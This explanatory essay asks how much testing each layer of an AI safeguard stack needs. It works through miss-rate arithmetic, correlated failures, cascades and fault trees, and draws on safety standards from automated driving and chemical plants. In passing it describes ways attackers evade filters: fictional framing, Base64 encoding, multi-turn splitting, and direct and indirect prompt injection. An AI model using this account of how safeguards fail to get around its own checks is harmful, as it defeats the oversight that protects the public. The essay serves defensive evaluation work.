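# How much each layer of an AI safeguard stack must be tested

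## Safeguard layers and what it means to test one

A company that offers a large language model to the public has to keep users from getting help with serious crimes, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a bank's computers. No single mechanism does this reliably, so developers combine several. They train the model to refuse, run separate programs that scan prompts and answers, and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. Each of these mechanisms is a safeguard layer, and all the layers of one system, as deployed, form its stack. Testing a layer takes money and scarce expert time, so a developer with five layers has reason to ask whether each needs as much testing as a lone safeguard would.

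### One request, followed through a stack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its GPT-5.6 models, describes most of the usual parts of a safeguard stack. Suppose a user wants help with a failed experiment on a dangerous respiratory virus and presents the request as a scene for a novel.

Account checks apply before the request is examined. OpenAI lets vetted life-science organisations apply for access to biological help that it withholds from everyone else, and this user has no such status. A suspicious history can tighten the limits further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, in which Astra, a later model, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. These checks mostly determine how strict the other layers will be.

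The next layer is an input classifier, a separate program that labels the prompt as harmful or harmless. The novel is meant to fool this classifier. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimal standard for such defences, recommends that filters decode common disguises such as Base64 and check the whole conversation, because a user can spread a harmful request over several turns. It also warns that indirect phrasing often gets past text filters, and advises against relying on them alone.

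If the prompt passes, it reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse such requests. This refusal training is also a layer, although it isn't a separate program. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological requests and trains its classifiers separately "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is OpenAI's stated aim, and measurement is needed to show whether the separation achieves it.

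As the model answers, its network produces large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on these activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind finds probes attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the rest of the answer or lets it resume.

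An output classifier scans the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built one that scores each part of the answer together with the prompt, because a passage about a novel's heroine and her "recipe" can look innocent without the prompt.

In the last layer, later review, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human, and OpenAI may then restrict, suspend or ban them. A ban cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it may still prevent the harm, because OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Later review may therefore do a lot to stop a whole campaign even though it does nothing about a single answer, so its effectiveness depends on which of the two counts as a "case".

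### What a test of one layer measures

To test a single layer, testers switch off the other layers or ignore their output, then give that layer test cases. OpenAI does this for refusal training when it runs jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around safeguards) against the model without the rest of its production stack. In an end-to-end test, testers leave every layer on and attack the stack as users encounter it.

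Both produce two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that get through, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks or refuses. On OpenAI's severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, gave a safe response 94.3% of the time with no other layer active, a miss rate of 5.7%. It wrongly refused 1.1% of the benign prompts. For its successor, GPT-6 Sol, the figures in OpenAI's September 2026 card for the GPT-6 models work out to a much lower miss rate, 0.2%, but a false refusal rate of 3.6%, roughly three times as high. Both rates depend on the prompts as well as the model. A harder set of prompts would have produced more misses from the same model.

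Testing depth is the amount of evidence required of a layer: the number and difficulty of tests, the hours of expert time, the independence of the testers, and the failure rate they must show. Much of the rest depends on the failure rate. Suppose testers draw cases at random from the attacks that a layer will face, and the layer blocks every one. They need 29 such cases to conclude with 95% confidence that the layer's miss rate is below 10%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Real attackers do not choose attacks at random, so these counts are too low for an actual safeguard, but they show roughly how much testing a developer saves by relaxing a layer's target from 1% to 10%.

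### Veto arrangements and cascades

Whether other layers can justify such a relaxation depends first of all on the wiring.

In a veto arrangement any layer can block on its own, so harm gets through only if all of them miss it. Take two layers that each miss one harmful case in ten. If they are independent, meaning that one layer's miss makes the other's no more and no less likely, the joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through) is the product:

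0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If two mediocre layers each miss one case in ten, and their misses are independent, the stack misses one in a hundred. A third layer of the same quality would bring that to one in a thousand. The hope that a stack can be strong even when its layers are weak rests on multiplying miss rates in this way.

Adding layers increases false refusals, because each layer can block a harmless request. Two layers that wrongly block 2% and 3% of harmless requests will together block close to 5%, or a little less if they sometimes block the same ones. The combined rate can also be higher than the single-layer rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and measured a false-refusal rate of 0.83, where the single-layer rates had suggested 0.60. Either rate would be too high for a product. They point out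 that layers in a real stack run in sequence, so a layer that alters the prompt changes what the next one receives, which may explain part of such a gap.

A cascade is wired the other way round: a later stage receives only what an earlier stage flagged. Developers build cascades to save computing costs. For every conversation with GPT-5.6, a fast topic classifier determines whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity at all, and only flagged content goes on to a slower "safety reasoner" that decides whether to block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the topic classifier flags 95% of harmful cases and the reasoner blocks 90% of the harmful cases it receives. The catch rates multiply:

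0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The cascade misses 14.5% of harmful cases, more than either stage would on its own. Each further stage raises the catch rate required of the others to keep the same total. For a total of 85.5%, the topic classifier must catch 85.5% of harmful cases if it works alone, but 95% with the reasoner behind it. If a third stage confirmed 95% of the harmful cases sent to it, the topic classifier would have to flag every harmful case to keep the total at 85.5%.

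A cascade reduces false refusals as well as cost. A flag from the screening stage only escalates a request, so a developer can set that stage to flag generously. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on production traffic, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Safety engineers draw such wirings as fault trees. The unwanted event is at the top and its possible causes are below, joined by gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below the gate happens, while any one cause is enough for an OR gate. The tree below combines both wirings and places a model's refusal training beside the cascade just described.

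```
Harmful answer reaches the user: 0.10 × 0.145 = 0.0145
└─ AND (veto arrangement)
   ├─ The model complies instead of refusing: 0.10
   └─ The cascade lets the answer through: 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145
      └─ OR (cascade)
         ├─ The topic classifier does not flag it: 0.05
         └─ The classifier flags it, the reasoner clears it: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
```

AND and OR are easy to mix up here because the tree tracks failures, not blocks. Any one layer in a veto arrangement can block a request, so the gate is an AND because every layer must fail for the request to get through. The gates are reversed for false refusals. A veto arrangement refuses a harmless request if any one layer makes a mistake, while a cascade refuses it only if every stage does.

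Some real systems are neither pure cascades nor pure veto arrangements. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one count as detections with no further check, and only those in between go to a full language model. The probe alone can therefore let a harmful prompt through, as in a cascade, or block a prompt, as in a veto arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues take a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores for exchanges that the probe escalates, so a confident score from one can outweigh a lukewarm score from the other. For designs like these, the layers' separate miss rates do not determine the combined one, even if the layers are independent.

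### When layers miss the same cases

The figure of 0.0145 at the top of the tree, like the 0.01 before it, assumes independence. If the assumption fails, one more number repairs the sum. The correlation phi runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how far two layers miss the same cases, with 0 for no association. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates. Then, as Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, for two layers facing the same input:

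joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula is an identity that follows from the definition of phi, so it requires no modelling assumptions. If each layer is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Phi is that covariance divided by the product of the scores' standard deviations, and that product is the square root in the formula. Solving for the joint miss rate gives the line above. When phi is zero, the second term vanishes, leaving the product rule.

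The second term can easily swamp the first:

| phi | Joint miss rate, two layers that each miss 10% | Joint miss rate, two layers that each miss 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a phi of 0.3, two layers that each miss 10% let through almost four times as much as the product rule predicts. Two layers that each miss 1% let through about thirty times as much as predicted at the same phi. So the better the layers are, the smaller the correlation needed to make the prediction badly wrong. The second layer still helps at a phi of 0.3, cutting a 10% miss rate to 3.7%, and Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that a further layer helps whenever it blocks anything that the others let through.

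In a cascade, correlation has the opposite effect and raises the combined catch rate, because both stages have to catch a case. The 0.855 above didn't assume independence, because the reasoner's 90% was its catch rate on the cases it receives. If testers had instead measured that 90% on all harmful cases, a positive phi would lift the combined catch rate above 85.5%, though never above 90%.

The identity holds only for layers that work in parallel on the same input, so it does not apply when a deployed layer rewrites the prompt. A modest-looking phi can mean that the weaker layer adds nothing, because phi cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 10% and another 1%, the highest possible phi is about 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer misses every case that the stronger one misses.

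### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Stacking imperfect protections is a much older practice than language models. It is called defence in depth, a term from military planning, where a commander who expects the front line to break prepares further lines behind it. Nuclear engineering adopted the term, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection. The designer has to make the layers independent. The commission's 1980 fire rules require plants to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start anyway, and to ensure that a fire that isn't put out promptly cannot stop a safe shutdown.

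The familiar picture of the idea, the Swiss cheese model, comes from the English psychologist James Reason. Flight Safety Australia traces it to his paper *The Contribution of Latent Human Failures to the Breakdown of Complex Systems*, and EBSCO's reference entry *Swiss cheese model* dates it to 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body, where the slices include conventions for marking sides on scans, signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and checking that mark again in the operating room.

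*Hot cheese*, a medical article that proposes a replacement for the picture, acknowledges that critics have called it simple and static. Its main gap for the present question is that it shows holes lining up but not how often they do. In EBSCO's account, the holes can open and close at random. If they also did so independently of one another, the product rule would hold and a stack of leaky slices would be very safe, but an attacker searches for a path through the holes deliberately, not at random.

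### The question and three answers to it

Safety engineers give a layer "credit" when they ease its testing requirement because other layers exist. Views differ on whether to give credit, and how much. One view is that each layer should get credit because only the harm that passes the whole stack matters, so each layer need only stop its share. Another is that every layer should meet the standard for a lone safeguard, because the layers may share weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A third is that the decision should be based on tests of the assembled stack instead of single-layer figures, since only those tests measure what an attacker would get.

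## The view that layers share the burden, so each can be tested less

The case for testing each layer less rests on how many tests it takes to show that misses are rare. A developer needs about a hundred times as many tests to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 as to show one below 1 in 100. Two independent layers that each miss 1 in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000, so the developer could test each layer only to the 1 in 100 level and multiply the results.

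### The test budget

Suppose a developer has to show that its stack misses fewer than 1 harmful case in 10,000, and tests the whole stack as one unit. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the stack blocks n randomly chosen cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence if a stack right at the limit would seldom produce one. For 95% confidence, "seldom" means at most 5% of the time:

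(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so:

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it gives about 30,000 tests, and the stack has to pass all of them. If the developer allows one miss, the number rises to about 47,000.

If two independent layers in a veto arrangement each miss at most 1 case in 100, the stack misses at most 1 in 10,000. Each layer needs 299 clean tests, so the pair needs 598, a fiftieth of the number needed to test the stack directly.

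That figure is slightly too favorable to the method. Each run of 299 tests has about a 5% chance of passing a layer that is right at its limit, so the developer can be only about 90% confident that both bounds hold (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). To be 95% confident in both, the developer can allow each layer a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly, which takes 368 tests per layer and 736 in all, still a fortyfold reduction.

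The 368 tests give a separate guarantee for each layer. A developer who needs a guarantee only on the product of the two miss rates can run 150 tests per layer instead. Among pairs of independent layers whose miss rates multiply to 1 in 10,000, the pair most likely to pass every test is the one in which each layer misses 1 in 100, and that pair passes all 300 tests less than 5% of the time.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general rule with separate guarantees. With k independent layers, each has to meet only the k-th root of the stack's target, and each gets a k-th of the permitted chance of error. For a target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the budget works out as follows:

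| Independent layers | Miss rate each must show | Clean tests per layer | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 2 | 1% | 368 | 736 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 87 | 261 |
| 4 | 10% | 42 | 168 |

Adding the second layer accounts for nearly all of the reduction in testing. With four layers, the developer relies on 42 tests of each, and each layer may let through one harmful case in ten.

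### The argument in automated driving

Makers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier, and some have stated this view explicitly. They have to show that a car's perception system almost never misses a pedestrian or another vehicle. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that showing this directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, even on their most favourable assumptions. The labelling alone would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Two independent subsystems would cut the requirement to about 52 million frames, and three would cut it to about 1.5 million.

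*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes this division of labour. It aims for one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, the amount that 3.3 million cars record in a year. The paper instead proposes to build three subsystems on different technologies, let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous, and "test each system separately" with on the order of 100,000 examples.

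The proposal allows some dependence between subsystems, as long as the chance of two failing together is at most c times the product of their separate failure rates, for some known constant c. In the two-layer example, suppose c is 10, so that the layers miss the same case up to ten times as often as independent layers would. The developer then has to show that each layer has a miss rate of about 1 in 316 instead of 1 in 100. That takes 1,165 tests per layer, or 2,330 in total, which is still about a thirteenth of the number needed to test the whole stack directly. But at those miss rates, a c of 10 corresponds to a correlation phi of only about 0.03, and the developer has to know that c is no larger.

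Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, works through a similar case at Intel. The goal is an average of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. He gives a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel a target of 10,000 hours each and multiplies the two to get 100 million hours, more than the goal requires. The multiplication treats each hour as one trial, in which sensing fails only if both channels fail. He estimates that a fleet of 100 vehicles could test a channel to the 10,000-hour target in a few months, which he calls "a significant reduction in the validation burden".

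Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, sells a design built on this reasoning. In *True Redundancy*, the company promises a "significantly lighter validation burden". Each channel would need tens of thousands of hours of test data, while a system that fuses all its sensors first would need hundreds of millions. Mobileye adds that a fused system would need the full amount again after every software update. The point about updates carries over well to language models, whose developers often retrain classifiers. A developer who replaces only an input classifier could retest it to 1 in 100 without retesting the whole stack to 1 in 10,000, as long as the new classifier is as independent of the other layers as the old one was.

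Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument, and the mathematics holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues, who have no such product, tested small image-recognition networks and concluded that "redundancy does not necessarily provide a solution to the testing problem". They also found that proving independence can take about as many tests as independence would save.

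### The same multiplication for language models

Writers on language models mostly use the product rule as a reason to add layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed remark that the reasoning behind layering "is rarely stated", and the further argument that each layer can therefore be tested less is even rarer.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) complain that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". They give a worked example of a direct prompt injection, in which a user types an instruction meant to override the system's rules. If the model refuses 60% of these, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, then the share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, even though no single layer would be acceptable alone. The rates are illustrative, so the 6% shows how the method works but doesn't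 measure any product's performance.

The more useful result in their model concerns attacks that some layers can't properly check. In an indirect injection, the hostile instruction is in a retrieved document that the input classifier doesn't properly read. With only the language model's own resistance, 80% of these attacks succeed. The input classifier lowers that only to 76%, and the output filter to 42%. A developer who counted on the input classifier to make up for the language model's weaknesses because it catches 70% of direct attacks would be badly wrong about indirect ones. Developers therefore have to work out how much one layer can make up for another separately for each kind of attack.

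*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, applies the product rule to several layers and estimates that attackers would succeed 0.045% of the time, against more than 90% for a single-layer defence. Under a pessimistic assumption about how strongly the layers' failures are correlated, the estimate rises to about 8%. That is nearly 180 times the estimate that assumes independence, but still a large improvement on one layer. Both estimates come from a model of the system.

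*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this view with a calculation. Ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would have a combined failure chance of one in ten billion, if their failures were independent and all ten had to fail together. That is 100 million times lower than the chance with a single technique that fails 1 time in 100. Dung and Mai then point out that the chance would still be 1 in 10 if the ten techniques were perfectly correlated, and most of their paper is about how far real techniques share their weaknesses.

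### Where a fault tree directs the effort

Engineers can test a stack less overall and still test some layers more than others. Safety engineers use a fault tree in two ways to identify the layers the stack relies on most.

The first is to list the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if the event would no longer follow once any one of those failures is taken away. The tree in the previous section, with a model's refusal training beside a cascade of a topic classifier and a reasoner, has two:

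- the model complies, and the topic classifier does not flag the request: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005
- the model complies, and the reasoner clears a request that the topic classifier flagged: 0.10 × 0.095 = 0.0095

These add up to the 0.0145 at the top of the tree. About two-thirds of the misses involve a mistake by the reasoner, so an hour spent finding those mistakes will probably do more good than an hour spent on the topic classifier. The model's compliance appears in both cut sets, so refusal training is the layer that matters most.

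A layer that forms a cut set by itself deserves the most attention, because no other layer can stop the attack if it fails. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, a request that retrieves a document the user has no right to see gets past the model, the input classifier and the output filter every time. Only access control on the document stops it, so testing the classifiers harder would not help against that attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends a framework "in which no single layer is sufficient", but still calls access control the most consequential layer, because the later safeguards can be enforced only if it holds. If someone can download a model's weights and run them without the developer's filters, those filters provide no protection.

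Engineers also calculate Birnbaum importance, a measure that takes its name from the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. It is the chance that the stack fails if a given layer always misses, minus the chance that it fails if that layer never misses. For two independent layers joined by an AND gate, a layer's importance is simply its partner's miss rate. Suppose layer A misses 1 case in 100 and layer B misses 1 in 10, so that the stack misses 1 in 1,000:

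importance of A = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1

importance of B = 0.01 − 0 = 0.01

Underestimating the stronger layer's miss rate matters ten times as much as underestimating the weaker layer's by the same amount, because the weaker layer catches less of what the other misses. If A's miss rate is 0.02 instead of the 0.01 the developer believes, the stack's miss rate doubles from 0.001 to 0.002. If B's is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the stack's rises only to 0.0011.

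The number of tests needed follows the same pattern. Showing both bounds with 95% confidence takes 368 clean tests of A and 36 of B, or 404 in total. Showing a bound of 1 in 1,000 by testing the stack directly would take 2,995.

A developer may want to estimate the stack's miss rate instead of just showing that it is below a limit. This is often the more realistic aim, because real layers fail some of their tests. With 1,000 tests in total, the most precise estimate comes from running about 770 on layer A and 230 on layer B, which gives a standard error of about 41% of the stack's miss rate. If the developer ran all 1,000 on the assembled stack, it would expect to see one miss, and the standard error would be about as large as the miss rate.

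A layer's importance helps more in deciding which layer to measure than which to repair. Halving either layer's miss rate halves the stack's miss rate, and B, which misses one case in ten, may well have faults that are easier to fix.

### Why a lone safeguard is hard to make good enough

These calculations would matter less if developers could build one excellent safeguard and test it thoroughly. Dung and Mai argue that they can't: "there is no single safety technique that guarantees sufficiently high safety", and catastrophic risks require a very high level. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its recent model Muse Spark refuses 98% of bioweapons requests, which means that 1 in 50 gets an answer. To bring that down to 1 in 10,000, the other layers would have to stop all but 1 in 200 of the requests that the model answers.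 That is hard, but less hard than reaching 1 in 10,000 through refusal training alone.

Whole systems fall short as well. Anthropic wrote in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses". This supports the claim that developers need several layers, but it lends less support to testing each layer lightly, since the systems it describes already had more than one.

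Expert time is the other constraint. Someone testing a biology safeguard has to invent a plausible disguise, carry the conversation through several turns and judge whether the answer would really help an attacker. If each case takes an expert one hour, 29,956 tests would take nearly 17 working years, and 736 would take about five months. Few people have the knowledge for this work, and testing thousands of ordinary cases would leave them less time to look for an attack that no layer covers.

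The argument is weaker where a program can write the prompts and grade the results. Running a classifier on 30,000 synthetic prompts takes few resources, so a developer can hardly cite limited resources as a reason to stop at 368. Testing each layer less because the others share the burden saves the most work where a human expert has to build and judge each case.

A strict layer also turns away legitimate users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores every request. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer picks a threshold and blocks everything above it. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, the threshold has to be about 0.67, and the classifier then refuses 25% of harmless requests. With two independent, equally good classifiers, each can miss 10% of harmful requests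 and the pair will still miss only 1%, so the threshold can rise to about 1.72. Each then refuses 4.3% of harmless requests, and together they refuse 8.4%, about a third as many as the single classifier. A third such classifier would bring this down to about 4%.

So a developer can loosen each layer and end up with a stack that is just as safe and less annoying. This depends on the layers making independent errors on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and on the developer actually loosening them. Stacking strict layers makes the stack more annoying, as happened with the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed combined. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested is a working system in which the first layer is loosened because another follows it, although its screening probe is allowed only more false alarms, not more misses.

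### What multiplication does to an error

Even if the layers are perfectly independent, the credit for layering is limited, because the stack's miss rate is the product of the layers' miss rates and any proportional error in one layer's estimate carries over in full. Suppose a developer believes that two layers each miss 1 case in 100, but one of them really misses 1 in 10. The stack then misses 1 case in 1,000, not the expected 1 in 10,000. The developer's estimate for the stack is off by a factor of ten, just as it would be if they had made the same mistake about a lone safeguard.

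Credit therefore lowers the target a layer has to meet, but not the relative precision with which the developer has to know its miss rate. If anything, the developer needs more precision, because errors in the layers' miss rates multiply. If the developer underestimates the miss rate of each of two layers by a factor of 3, the estimate for the stack is too low by a factor of 9. When the errors all run in the same direction, keeping the stack's estimate within a factor of 2 requires knowing each layer's miss rate to within a factor of about 1.4 for two layers, or about 1.2 for four.

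The 368 tests guard against such errors when they come from bad luck in sampling, but not when they come from a test set that differs from real attacks. Suppose one real attack in ten takes a form that the testers never tried, such as a language the classifier handles badly, and the layer misses all of those. Its true miss rate is then at least 10%, even if it passed all 368 tests, and it might also have passed 30,000 tests of the same kind. The arithmetic supports running fewer tests on each layer, but not making those tests easier or less varied, or giving them to less skilled testers.

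## Standards that let redundancy lower a component's requirement

Safety standards in several older industries specify how far one protective layer may rely on another. Most of them lower a component's requirement when other layers back it up, but they also limit the reduction, require engineers to show that the layers are independent, and keep some tests at full strength regardless of the number of layers.

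### Chemical plants

In the mid-1990s, chemical companies and standards bodies were drafting the first rules for automatic shutdown systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Some drafts would have set a minimum reliability for these systems with little regard for the plant's other protections. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some of the engineers who developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) needed it in order to resist those requirements. LOPA is now the preferred way in many countries to work out how reliable a shutdown function has to be under IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industry.

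An analyst takes one cause of one accident at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails when needed. That probability is the counterpart of a miss rate. If the resulting frequency is higher than the company tolerates, a shutdown function has to reduce it to the tolerated level.

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511. In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water, the pressure rises, a plastic column bursts, and the escaping vapor catches fire near a worker.

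| Event or condition | Frequency or probability |
|---|---|
| The cooling water fails | 0.1 per year |
| The control system does not cut off the steam | 0.1 |
| The operator does not respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
| The relief valve does not open | 0.01 |
| An ignition source is present | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the restricted area | 0.1 |
| All of these together | 10⁻⁷ per year |

Suppose the company tolerates this accident at most once in 100 million years, or 10⁻⁸ per year (an invented and very strict limit). The existing protections leave it ten times too frequent, so the shutdown function may fail at most one time in ten:

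10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁷ = 0.1

If the analysis gave no credit to the control system, the alarm and the relief valve, the accident's frequency would be 10⁻³ per year, and the shutdown function could fail at most once in 100,000 demands. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, while 29 such tests are enough to show a failure rate below one in ten.

Not every protection earns this credit. To count as an independent protection layer in the draft, it has to cut the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. It also needs four properties:

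- specificity: its purpose is to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event
- independence: it does not depend on the other layers that protect against the same event
- dependability: its designers have dealt with both random breakdowns and design faults
- auditability: the plant can test it regularly

Rausand writes in lecture slides that, for a layer to be considered independent, engineers must demonstrate that it has no potential for common-cause failure (several layers failing from one shared cause) with any other layer they count.

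The ordinary control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, gets limited credit for reducing risk. In the example, the staff had never known the temperature control to fail, but the analysts still could not claim a chance of failure below 0.1. HSL (2016), from the British safety regulator's laboratory, gives the IEC 61511 limit as a risk reduction factor of less than 10. It also gives a minimum of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, for the rate that can be claimed when the control system itself causes the trouble.

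In the example, a failure of the steam control loop is such a case. The control system is then the cause and no longer counts as a layer, so the accident becomes ten times as frequent, at 10⁻⁶ per year. (The draft's text gives 10⁻⁵, but its table and the multiplication both give 10⁻⁶.) Under the same invented limit, the shutdown function may then fail at most one time in a hundred.

LOPA lowers the reliability a layer needs, but engineers still have to demonstrate that reliability. According to Bridges and colleagues, a layer gets no credit unless the plant maintains it well enough to achieve the claimed value, tests it, and keeps records that someone audits. Bad test results from the plant override any handbook figure. Many companies don't meet these requirements, according to the same paper, and most have no program for testing whether operators respond to critical alarms.

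Relief valves show why the plant's own records matter. In studies that several companies shared, the valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But in about 1% to 4% of cases, workers had left a block valve (which isolates the relief valve for maintenance) closed, even though it was tagged as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore set the failure probability of a relief valve with a block valve at 0.1. A site can claim a lower figure only if an independent audit shows that workers leave block valves closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs more reliable hardware. Using 0.1 instead of 0.01 for the relief valve in the reactor example would make the shutdown function's requirement ten times stricter.

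Bridges and colleagues also rule out counting the same work crew twice in one scenario. They say that if the layers aren't independent, engineers cannot use LOPA and need a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent the dependence.

### One extra level for a second element

IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 and the main car standard derive, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that a plant rarely needs, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, which means a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

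The standard treats random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Random hardware failures come from wear and breakage, and engineers can estimate their rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance. A software bug, the usual example, is in every copy of the program and makes every copy fail under the same conditions. Reeve (2014) states in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, a talk for engineers who apply the standard, that nobody can quantify systematic failures.

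For systematic faults, IEC 61508 rates a component's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. The rating reflects how confident engineers may be that the component's design is sound enough for the corresponding SIL. The evidence comes mostly from how the manufacturer developed and checked the component, or from a record of reliable use.

Redundancy raises systematic capability (SC) by at most one level. Two sufficiently independent SC 2 elements can together reach SC 3, but adding more SC 2 elements does not raise it further.

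An example from Reeve shows that the standard gives redundancy less credit against design faults than against breakdowns. Three redundant elements have hardware ratings of SIL 2, SIL 1 and SIL 2. Because the function survives any two hardware faults, the hardware rules add two levels to the highest rating, which gives SIL 4. For design faults, the elements have systematic capabilities of 2, 2 and 3, and the rule adds only one level to the lowest, which gives 3. The lower result applies, so the subsystem can be rated no higher than SIL 3.

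Engineers must also justify the extra level with an analysis of common causes as deep as the function's SIL requires. *Systematic Safety Integrity*, a guide from the consultancy Kenexis, lists possible ways to achieve independence under the standard: different approaches to the same task, different technologies, no shared parts or services, and no shared maintenance or test procedures. Two identical devices normally get no extra level. *Systematic Safety Integrity* also questions whether different devices always deserve one, and disagrees with experts who call systematic failures "unlikely" in such devices.

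Much of the testing remains even when a component drops a level. In the table Reeve reproduces for validating a complete safety system, functional testing is "highly recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with the same high effectiveness. Moving from SIL 3 to SIL 2 mainly reduces how thorough supporting work such as simulation, failure analysis and documentation must be.

### The beta factor

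Redundant hardware can also fail from a common cause. The same fluid can corrode two valves, or one technician can miscalibrate two sensors. Engineers often represent this with a beta factor, the fraction of failures in one channel (one of the redundant parts) that also disable the other. Nuclear engineers introduced the model in the 1970s. An annex to IEC 61508 has a checklist for estimating beta from features such as physical separation and diversity. For a pair of channels, it gives values between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves.

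Suppose two channels each fail 1 time in 100 and beta is 10%. A shared cause then takes out both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each channel, coincide only by chance:

joint failure rate = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

The pair fails about 1 time in 1,000 (0.0011), whereas the product rule would have given 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from shared causes, so adding a third channel with the same exposure to them would lower the rate only to about 0.0010. For channels that rarely fail, beta is almost the same as the correlation phi, so two layers that each miss 1% and have a phi of 0.1 have practically the same joint miss rate as this pair.

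A known beta changes how many tests are needed to show that a stack misses fewer than 1 case in 10,000. The counts below assume two equally good layers in a veto arrangement and 95% confidence in both bounds. Testing the stack as one unit takes 29,956 tests without a miss.

| Beta | Highest miss rate allowed for each layer | Clean tests for both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 736 |
| 1% | about 1 in 160 | about 1,200 |
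| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 7,400 |

At a beta of 10%, the saving falls from fortyfold to fourfold. These tests don't measure beta, because the developer runs them on each layer separately. Plant engineers take beta from a checklist based on long experience with sensors and valves, but no comparable record exists for language model safeguards.

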